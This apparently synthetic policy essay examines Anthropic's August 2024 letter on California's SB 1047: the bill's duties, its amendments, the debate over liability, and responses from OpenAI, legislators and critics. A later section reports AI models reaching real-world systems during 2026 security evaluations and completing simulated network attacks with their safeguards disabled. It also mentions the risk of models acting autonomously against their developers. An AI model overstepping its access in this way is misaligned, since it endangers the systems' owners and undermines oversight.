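# Anthropic's August 2024 Letter on California's SB 1047

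## What SB 1047 required, and how it was amended after Anthropic's objections

On 21 August 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, about Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a state bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Amodei judged that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", as quoted in techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*, but he did not ask the governor to sign it. He was assessing a version that legislators had rewritten a few days earlier, partly along lines Anthropic had proposed in July.

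State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it, which in California means they promoted it from outside the legislature. The Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The Assembly, the lower house, then amended it in June, in July and twice in August.

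### Which models and which harms

The main duties fell on the developer of a "covered model". Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer estimated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company with its own data centres could not avoid coverage by citing lower internal costs.

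A company could also become a developer by fine-tuning an existing model, or training it further on additional data, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The dollar figure was added in August. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Calvin presented it as a protection for open-source developers, since anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations and no agency could change that. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), an existing state body, would have reset the operation thresholds each year by regulation, while the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

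Many of the duties extended to "covered model derivatives", such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The marked-up text in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) shows that the August amendments added the $10 million condition to the definitions of both a fine-tuned derivative and a new covered model. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for $1 million as neither. This was probably a drafting error, since cheap fine-tuning is an obvious way to strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. A court might have declined to apply the literal reading, because the bill called for its terms to be construed liberally.

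All of this was aimed at preventing "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
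- the same toll from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill set no number for "mass casualties". It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The August amendments added the words "ordinary person". Calvin explained that, if a model did the expert work of combining obscure virology papers to make a bioweapon, the harm would not be excluded just because each paper was public. The bill also excluded harms to which a covered model had not materially contributed, such as when a malicious actor built the model into other software that was just as dangerous without it.

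### What a developer had to do

Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for managing catastrophic risk over the life of the model. The plan had to set out protective measures, a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions for shutting the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer then had to follow the plan as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review it every year and publish a copy. The developer could redact the published copy only to protect public safety, trade secrets and information that other laws made confidential. California's Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version.

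Before training, the developer also had to have cybersecurity adequate for the risks, including attacks by sophisticated and well-funded adversaries, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown meant halting the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The developer also had to record the tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and make the model's actions traceable to it. The bill prohibited releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

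"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law, which covers harm caused by carelessness. The standard requires the precautions a reasonable person would take in the same situation. For AI developers, the California Legislature listed four considerations, none of them conclusive: the quality of the SSP, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company investigated and managed the risks. Because of the comparison with other developers, a better protocol at one company would have given a court reason to expect more of its competitors.

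Other duties continued for as long as the model was in use. From 1 January 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. An executive at the level of chief technology officer or above had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer also had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Safety incidents included the theft of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) and the critical failure of a control.

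The bill also placed duties on cloud companies. An operator of a large computing cluster had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, find out whether the customer meant to do so, and be able to shut down the customer's computing. The bill also protected employees who gave the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner evidence that their company was breaking the bill's rules. They could also report that any AI model, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken a law. "Employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

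### The July letter

Anthropic first set out its position in a letter of 23 July 2024 from Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The letter was headed "Support if Amended", a formal position in California lobbying meaning that the writer will support a bill if the legislature makes stated changes. Anthropic would support the bill if legislators made all of its amendments, "may or may not" support it if they made only some, and would not support it as it stood (Anthropic, 2024).

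Anthropic agreed with what it called the "safety core" of SB 1047, which was that frontier companies should have a plan like an SSP, the public should know how the plan works, and companies should have an incentive to make it effective. It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement. Under the July text, the state could sue a developer for large penalties if it thought the developer's SSP fell short of the required standard, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic thought the field was too young for the state to know which precautions work, so it proposed a "deterrence model" instead. Each company would decide what its SSP contained, and the state would check only that the company published the plan and was honest about following it. If a poor SSP materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability for the harm, even if someone else had misused the model.

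Most of the specific requests followed from this. Anthropic wanted to allow enforcement before harm occurred only if a company had failed to write, publish or implement an SSP, if it had made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent and catastrophic risk to public safety. It wanted the quality of a developer's SSP to be a factor in deciding whether the developer had exercised reasonable care. It also wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office to oversee developers, from the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the June version, in which the Division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, accredited their auditors, advised the Attorney General on violations and charged fees to pay for its work.

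Anthropic also asked for changes to provisions it considered unnecessary for preventing catastrophes. It wanted to remove the section that required developers and cloud companies to sell access at uniform, public prices, and the section containing the customer checks for cloud companies, which it said duplicated federal requirements. It asked to narrow the whistleblower section to false statements about an SSP and failures to comply with one, because it feared spurious complaints that would leak intellectual property.

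Anthropic also listed "minor" changes, some of them substantial. It asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, arguing that the short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. It also asked to delete references to perjury and remove the open-ended last category of critical harm.

### What the legislature changed

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11 to 3 on 15 August, with amendments that Wiener had proposed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* described them as a response to stakeholders including Anthropic. (The Center's political arm was a sponsor of the bill.) The Assembly wrote the changes into the text on 19 August, two days before Amodei's letter.

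| Anthropic's request | The amended bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty of perjury | A "statement of compliance" replaced the certification under penalty of perjury | Met |
| Remove uniform pricing | Section removed | Met |
| Make SSP quality a factor in judging reasonable care | First of four listed factors | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division abolished; GovOps took over its main duties, under a Board of Frontier Models | Partly met |
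| Narrow pre-harm enforcement | Penalties on developers only for harm or imminent danger; injunctions still available | Partly met |
| Remove customer checks by cloud companies | Kept | Not met |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | 72 hours kept | Not met |
| Narrow whistleblower protections | Broad protections kept; contractors' paperwork reduced | Not met |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept | Not met |

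The Assembly amended the bill once more on 22 August, the day after Amodei wrote, and the two houses passed that version on 28 and 29 August. The marked-up versions on CalMatters show one substantive change, to the rules for members of the Board. Members had to be independent, could hold no financial interest in a company the Board regulated, and could serve at most eight consecutive years. On all nine requests, the bill that passed was the same as the one Amodei had assessed.

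Whether the amendments met Anthropic's objection to the Frontier Model Division depends on what it disliked about the Division. Anthropic had suggested giving GovOps one task, which was to raise the computing threshold so that the bill covered fewer models as knowledge of the risks improved. The amended bill let GovOps "update" the threshold, which could mean lowering it, although the $100 million minimum would still have excluded cheaper models. GovOps also had to write binding rules for auditors and issue annual guidance on preventing critical harm. The Board had to approve the updates, rules and guidance, and it grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. Anthropic had complained in July that developers would have to "consider" state guidance that nobody had yet written. The amended bill kept that requirement and made GovOps responsible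 for writing the guidance.

Anthropic had more success with several of its smaller requests. The July text required the SSP to specify, before training, which tests and results would be sufficient to show that the model was safe, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Anthropic called this impractical because a training run can last for months and the tests change in the meantime. The amended bill required a testing procedure at the start and moved the detailed records to the point of release. Anthropic also described a catch-22 in which the bill might have barred outside testers from a model until someone had tested it. An exemption for "reasonable evaluation" seems to have resolved this. Anthropic wanted courts to order that a dangerous model be stored securely instead of deleted, and legislators removed the explicit mention of deletion and shutdown as remedies. For fine-tuning,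 it proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, and legislators adopted the $10 million figure. They did not accept its request to exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from the definition of critical harm. The amended bill made an exception only where its requirements would strictly conflict with a developer's contract with the federal government.

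Some of the August changes were on neither of Anthropic's lists. The most important replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. The July version had required an SSP to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It said this did not mean full or practical certainty, but the developer still had to secure a result. Reasonable care is a standard of conduct, which a developer could meet even if its model did harm. Calvin justified the change by saying that models behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Legislators also loosened the ban on release, which had applied to an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause critical harm, by changing "can" to "will". They tightened the audit rules, however, moving the first annual audits from 2028 to 2026 and adding penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented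 their findings.

### How the penalties worked

SB 1047 allowed the Attorney General to seek civil penalties, injunctions and damages, and the August amendments changed the conditions for each. A civil penalty is a sum that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to the state, without a criminal conviction. An injunction (or "injunctive relief") is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and damages are compensation for harm.

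According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version allowed injunctions and damages only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but put no such condition on the civil penalty. Section 22606 of the August text instead limited the main civil penalty to violations that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The bill itself no longer put any such condition on injunctions. Calvin pointed out that general California law allows them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable".

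The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training, at market prices, for a first violation, and 30 per cent for any later one. For example, a developer might train a model using $200 million of computing power and fail to take reasonable care over safeguards. If someone used the model to damage a hospital's computer network as a result, the court could impose a penalty of up to $20 million, or up to $60 million for a later violation with similar consequences. The penalty could apply even if the damage were far below $500 million, because it required only ordinary harm, not a critical harm.

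If the same developer never published an SSP and no harm occurred, it would owe no penalty of this kind, though the Attorney General could ask a court to order publication. Here the amendment limited enforcement more than Anthropic had asked, since the July letter had accepted enforcement against a company with no published SSP. Anthropic had also wanted the state to have no say over an SSP's content before a catastrophe, but under the amended bill the Attorney General could still ask a court to order improvements to an SSP that did not meet the standard of reasonable care.

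Cloud companies and auditors faced separate, much smaller penalties, whether or not their violations caused harm. The maximum was $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations.

On top of the penalties, the bill allowed damages, legal costs and, in some cases, punitive damages. It did not cap the damages, and in a catastrophe they would have mattered far more than the penalty, because a cyberattack that only just reached the $500 million threshold for critical harm would have caused damage worth 25 times the largest first penalty on the $200 million model.

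## What the August letter argued

Amodei's letter on behalf of Anthropic (2024) has two parts. The first weighs the benefits and drawbacks of the amended SB 1047. The second sets out what Anthropic wanted from any law on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), whether or not this bill passed. Amodei considered the danger real and close, writing that Anthropic's work with specialists in biodefence and cybersecurity pointed to a potential for serious misuse "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". He also thought that companies like Anthropic could feasibly comply, and that most smaller ones would fall outside the bill.

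### The three benefits

Amodei began with the duty to adopt an SSP and be honest about it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had such policies voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish one, as Anthropic noted in its July letter. By August, some developers still had none and others had been vague about theirs. Amodei added that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its protocol or its test results. That was probably an overstatement, since general laws against deceptive business practices already existed, but no law required a company to have a protocol.

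He also told the governor that the details of an SSP would be up to each company, although the amended bill set requirements for its contents.

The next benefit was deterrence. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, did not clearly settle when an AI developer was responsible for what others did with its model. The bill made it clearer that a developer might share responsibility for foreseeable harm, and courts would have to consider the quality of its SSP. A company with a weak SSP would be more likely to lose in court, so it would have a reason to write a good one before anything went wrong.

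Amodei also expected the bill to advance the science of reducing AI risk. Nobody yet knew the best precautions. He took this as a reason not to legislate in detail too early, but also as a reason to push companies to fund the research instead of spending everything on making their models more capable. A company that expected a court to read its SSP would have to work out which risks were foreseeable and have safeguards ready by the time its models became dangerous. Anything that weakened the threat of liability would also weaken this incentive to do research.

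### Why Anthropic preferred liability to rules

Amodei said little about why the bill should rely so heavily on liability, because Anthropic had made that case in July. Anthropic had argued that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent such use. An AI developer, however, can in principle train its model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them. Each SSP would publicly record what one company considered reasonable care, and companies would change their views as they learned where the threats lay.

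The comparison works best for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once a company has published a model's weights, other people can train away its refusals, and the company is more like the laptop manufacturer. But a court could still ask whether its decision to publish them was reasonable.

Anthropic drew on its own experience to argue that the state should not set the content of SSPs. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first in the industry, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that legislators and officials, who had never built a frontier model, would choose the wrong precautions and lock the industry into them. It also hoped that deterrence would appeal to honest sceptics,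 because a company that did not believe in catastrophic risk could skip the precautions at its own peril.

But if nobody knows the best precautions, neither do judges and juries. A court can see what went wrong in the case before it, and under the amended bill it could compare the developer's SSP with those of its competitors. Hindsight, though, can make a reasonable decision look careless. Anthropic was in effect betting that before the first catastrophe, the industry would learn enough for a court to recognise a bad plan.

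### What still worried Amodei

Amodei's longest objection concerned GovOps and the auditors. Developers did not have to follow GovOps's guidance on SSPs, but its rules for auditors would be binding, and the auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty to take reasonable care. Amodei did not explain how this could lead back to pre-harm enforcement, but GovOps could, for example, tell auditors to treat its guidance as the measure of reasonable care. A developer that departed from the guidance would then get a bad audit, which the Attorney General could take to court before anyone had been harmed.

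He did not expect this to happen. His "best understanding" was that the arrangement would not cause unnecessary enforcement, and he pointed out that developers did not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations. He thought the state might even end up with clear standards and a well-functioning audit system. But if officials implemented the rules badly, audits might neglect the core safety questions.

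Amodei separately noted that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred. He called this "a vector for overreach", though a much narrower one than the July text had allowed. He described the authority as broad and did not mention the limits that general California law puts on injunctions.

He then listed three requests from July that legislators had not met, on customer checks by cloud companies, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the scope of whistleblower protections. He gave no new arguments for them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *AI #78* that legislators had kept the 72-hour deadline to match an existing requirement for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Amodei thought the burdens were "likely to be manageable" if the state took a judicious approach. If the bill became law, he wanted officials to concentrate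 on catastrophic risks and resist using it for unrelated goals.

### What any law would need

In the second part of the letter, Amodei described a dilemma that he thought partly explained why experts disagreed so much about SB 1047. AI's rapid progress made regulation urgent but also hard to write, because methods of reducing risk were changing too and often looked more like research problems than established practice.

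He proposed regulation that could adapt. A law could rely on outside auditors, create incentives without prescribing behaviour, or require a safety process without specifying its contents. Prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might make more sense "in as little as 2-3 years", when best practices were better established. By his estimates, serious risks could arrive a year or two before that, and in the meantime the public would have to rely on incentives and companies' own judgement.

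In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic could not ask for very adaptable regulation and also be so suspicious of how that regulation might adapt. The two positions are compatible if companies do the adapting, which Amodei seems to have had in mind. But Amodei also listed auditors as a way to make regulation adaptable, and then worried about the agency that would update the rules for auditors.

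Amodei in theory preferred federal regulation, because the worst risks concern national security, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. He suggested that California could borrow federal expertise by using guidance from the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

He considered three features essential to any framework. It should make companies' safety practices transparent, because at the time neither the public nor lawmakers could check whether a company was following its own plan. It should also give companies an incentive to make their plans effective. Under transparency alone, a company could publish a very weak plan and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He mentioned liability, insurance regulation, and private regulators with their own incentive to prevent catastrophes as possible ways to create that incentive.

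The remaining essential was to minimise collateral damage. Amodei feared that people would come to associate preventing catastrophes with "burdensome or illogical rules". In November 2024, after the veto, he predicted in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that companies which had to hire ten lawyers and run tests on something clearly harmless would decide that the risks were nonsense. After six months of that, he expected a "durable consensus against regulation".

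He also gave Fridman a simpler argument for mandatory rules than any in the letter, which was that the public is still in danger if only three out of five companies are careful. He thought nobody should trust AI companies, including Anthropic, to keep voluntary promises when no one is checking.

In the letter, Amodei partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition to it, saying they had underrated collateral damage until very late. Mowshowitz blamed a disinformation campaign by people who would mostly have opposed any bill. Amodei partly agreed in the interview, where he dismissed claims that the bill would drive companies out of California or damage open-source AI as "mostly nonsense", but he still thought the original version had been clumsy and burdensome.

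### Whether the letter was an endorsement

Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, but added in the next sentence that "we are not certain of this". He offered the letter to help Governor Newsom decide on the bill, but did not ask him to sign it or say that Anthropic supported it.

The July letter had "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in its subject line, while the August one had only the bill's number and Wiener's name. The omission was meaningful because advocacy groups in California advise people to state their position there, apparently so that the governor's staff can sort the letters. When Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, shared the letter online, he wrote, "This isn't an endorsement".

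Some readers took the letter as an endorsement anyway. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company had "announced its support" for the amended bill, with some reservations. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had technically not endorsed it, but thought the letter's details were favourable enough for a full endorsement. This is a fair reading. Amodei did not expect the audit rules to cause unnecessary enforcement, and thought his other concerns were manageable too. The letter was also far more favourable than OpenAI's letter opposing the bill, sent the same day.

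The two men also disagreed about how much Anthropic had won. Amodei called the amended bill "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's version, while Mowshowitz estimated that legislators had met at least 75 per cent of the requests, weighted by importance. Mowshowitz's estimate was generous, because in *AI #78* he counted abolishing the Frontier Model Division as a complete success, although GovOps had taken over its main duties, and the whistleblower request as mostly met, although the broad protections remained. "Halfway" seems more accurate for the major requests but too low for the minor ones.

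Anthropic did not break a promise by withholding support, since it had committed itself only if legislators made all of its amendments. But withholding support was a choice, and the company was much plainer about a later California bill, which Anthropic (2025) backed that September under the headline "Anthropic is endorsing SB 53". Amodei also later described SB 1047 more warmly than he had in his letter. He told Fridman that Anthropic had felt "quite positively" about the bill by the end, and that it was the only AI company to have done so in a detailed way. The governor had already vetoed the bill by then, so this statement did not commit Anthropic to anything.

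### Objections to relying on liability

Critics in online discussions of the July letter pointed out that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion contributes to a catastrophe. If the damage is $1 billion, the developer can pay, so the prospect of liability gives it the right incentive. If the damage is $400 billion, the developer goes bankrupt and the victims bear almost all of the loss.

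This changes which precautions a developer would pay for. A safeguard that reduces the probability of the $400 billion catastrophe by one percentage point saves society $4 billion on average (1 per cent of $400 billion), but saves the developer only $50 million (1 per cent of the $5 billion it could lose). A company that cared only about money would refuse to spend $100 million on the safeguard, even though it would save society 40 times that amount. Smaller catastrophes might teach companies to be careful, but only if they happened well before the large one.

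The critics proposed penalising the risk itself, as governments do when they fine nuclear power stations for unsafe practices that have not caused an accident. Another proposal was to make developers buy insurance for a very large sum. An insurer would charge a careless company more, so the company would pay for its risks in advance. This works only if insurers can tell which precautions reduce the risk and can pay the claims without going bankrupt. Amodei named insurance regulation as a possible incentive in August, but Anthropic had not asked for compulsory insurance in July. Without compulsory insurance, liability is weakest against the largest catastrophes, and the audits and injunctions that worried Amodei were the parts of the bill that could still have worked against them.

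Mowshowitz was "baffled" that a company that expected very powerful AI soon would resist almost any enforcement before harm occurred. Other critics argued that if serious misuse was one to three years away, and a new government office needed two or three years to become useful, the state had to start building it at once.

One argument against the Frontier Model Division was that a state office might be the wrong body to deal with dangerous models. If only a few large companies had such models, and could contain them, the office would have little to do. If small companies were close behind, the problem might call for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which California does not control. The argument is reasonable, but it fits poorly with Amodei's letter, because he doubted that Congress would act in time. If he was right, a state office might have been the only one available.

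Amodei's letter to Newsom discussed people misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but not models that act against their developers' intentions. Yet the July letter had named AI that acts "autonomously in destructive ways" as a catastrophic risk, and Amodei spoke to Fridman about "autonomy and misuse" together. He may have thought misuse would be easier to explain to a governor, but the omission made deterrence look stronger than it was. Liability for an autonomous model's actions is possible in principle, but if people permanently lost control of a model, there might be no working courts to enforce it.

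The omission looks more serious after 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The people running these tests were studying the models' abilities, so a law aimed only at malicious users would not have addressed the problem.

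### The forecast of one to three years

Amodei forecast that AI might become capable enough for serious misuse sometime between August 2025 and August 2027. He did not say when a catastrophe would happen. The evidence from 2026 supports his forecast for cyberattacks.

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that a model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both did so without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median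 of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public could not necessarily have done the same. No people were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI still concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. One of OpenAI's tests for this rating is whether a model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

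Other results suggest that the models still had limits. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the "hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category.

Criminals' use of AI was also growing. In September 2026, Martin reported that cyberattacks had not yet risen to match the record number of security fixes that software companies were issuing. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The centre's head expected AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*). These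 accounts describe more frequent attacks but no damage on the scale of SB 1047's critical harms, and they have no bearing on Amodei's forecast about biology.

The timing gives some support to the critics who wanted California to start early. AISI dates from 2023, so it had about three years to build expertise before it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Those critics assumed that a Californian office would need two or three years to become useful. On that assumption, an office founded in August 2024 would have been ready between August 2026 and August 2027, after Mythos Preview had completed the first network.

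## How companies, legislators and safety advocates responded

News reports differed on how strongly Anthropic supported the bill. Nidumolu's Reuters report, *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, quoted Amodei's verdict and his admission that the company was not certain of it. Shirin Ghaffary of Bloomberg wrote that Anthropic was "voicing support" but had stopped short of a full endorsement. Trade outlets were less precise. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) and THE Journal both said the company had "announced its support". Pure AI ran the headline *Anthropic CEO Backs New California AI Legislation, with Some Reservations*, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki.

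Reuters wrongly reported that the revised bill had dropped a government oversight committee, when the bill had kept the Board of Frontier Models.

### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

OpenAI (2024) also wrote on 21 August, but to Wiener, and copied the governor. Its subject line included the word "OPPOSE". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said OpenAI shared the aim of developing frontier AI safely but wanted the federal government to set the rules. He argued that federal agencies should handle chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because they have the expertise and can deal with the international consequences. He said that if states competed for the same few experts, every agency would be weaker. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, that a federal framework would help the US keep its lead over China, and that the bill might drive engineers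 out of California. He would leave matters such as deepfakes, bias in hiring and the building of data centres to the states.

Wiener answered the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. He pointed out that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" and that OpenAI had repeatedly promised to do the safety testing the bill required. On national security, he cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. He said leaving California would not help companies avoid the bill, because it covered any developer doing business there. Fortune (2024) reported that he called the claim that companies would leave a "tired argument". The industry had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law.

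Wiener was nearly right that Kwon had not criticized the bill's provisions. Kwon mentioned SSPs and the Board of Frontier Models, but objected only to a state being in charge of them. But Kwon's point about scarce experts was a real criticism of any state office, and Wiener did not answer it.

Wiener, Kwon and Amodei all thought federal rules would be best, but they disagreed about what California should do in the meantime, since Amodei and Wiener doubted that Congress would act. Kwon listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported, which would have given the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widened access to computing for research, and funded AI education. As he described them, none would have required a developer to have a safety plan.

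Mowshowitz asked in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* whether OpenAI would support an identical federal law. He also pointed out that OpenAI was backing AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content that would in practice have set rules for the whole country. OpenAI had not contradicted itself outright, because Kwon had named deepfakes as a proper subject for states. But a patchwork of labelling laws would be as awkward for companies as a patchwork of safety laws.

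Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, responded on 23 August with the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). They said they had joined the company to make its systems safe, and warned that the race to build more general AI could lead to unprecedented cyberattacks or help people make biological weapons. They contrasted OpenAI's opposition with its earlier calls for regulation. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that the government should license powerful models, a requirement that would have been much stricter than SB 1047.

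### The other opponents

Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Nidumolu reports that Meta warned the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. Meta had a particular reason to worry because it published the weights of its Llama models and could not recall them if someone misused them. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) also lists Mozilla, the open-source organisation behind Firefox, among the opponents.

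Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made a much more detailed case against the bill in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, before the amendments. It objected that executives would have to guess, under penalty of perjury, how likely and how large a catastrophe might be, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, making the statements useless. It also warned that startups would lose access to a model they relied on if a court ordered the developer to shut it down. It argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening trade between states for almost no local benefit, and that bioweapons and large cyberattacks were already illegal.

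The firm's argument that the bill would soon cover many startups was weaker. It pointed out that several startups had raised more than $100 million, but the bill's threshold was the cost of the computing used to train one model. It also said that training at least three existing models had taken more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, not to a model's entire training.

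Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill after the August amendments, which removed the perjury provision and addressed some of the firm's other objections. At the end of the month, Martin Casado, one of its partners, was still calling the bill harmful to California.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, also opposed the bill after the amendments. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated 22 August, it called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. Nearly a third of small businesses in California already used AI, and the Chamber worried most that they might lose the open-source models that helped them compete with larger companies. It did not discuss the amendments, and the congressional criticisms it cited all predated them.

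The first of those criticisms came from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley. In a letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she told Wiener that she rarely commented on state legislation but felt obliged to because this bill was moving quickly. She thought the bill addressed hypothetical risks while largely ignoring demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes, and that it relied on safety standards that did not yet exist.

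In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that California usually deals with such problems in separate bills, and listed nine then before the legislature. He pointed to draft federal guidance on dangerous models and argued that a state that waited for complete standards would never legislate. He also corrected her on the reach of the shutdown requirement.

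On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, saying that it had "very little public safety benefit", Roll Call reports. Wiener replied in Government Technology that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She did not fault any specific provision, and referred readers to Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford. Pelosi did not mention that Li had founded a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a connection that the writer Scott Alexander highlighted on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

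The House members wrote again on 19 August, to Robert Rivas, Speaker of the Assembly. In the letter, also published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), they credited legislators with adding "flexibility and clarity" but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". According to *AI #78*, Lofgren still objected that the bill had little evidence behind it, used arbitrary thresholds, and exposed open-source developers to liability. She also objected that it dealt with risks that were the federal government's responsibility, an objection no amendment could have met.

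### Whether the amendments changed minds

The amendments moved some individual critics but none of the large organisations. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had said the bill went too far, now called it "very reasonable". Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said successive changes had resolved his two main concerns: that the bill would gradually cover more models and that its shutdown rule would in effect ban open source. The policy writer Dean Ball accepted that the bill had improved but still opposed it.

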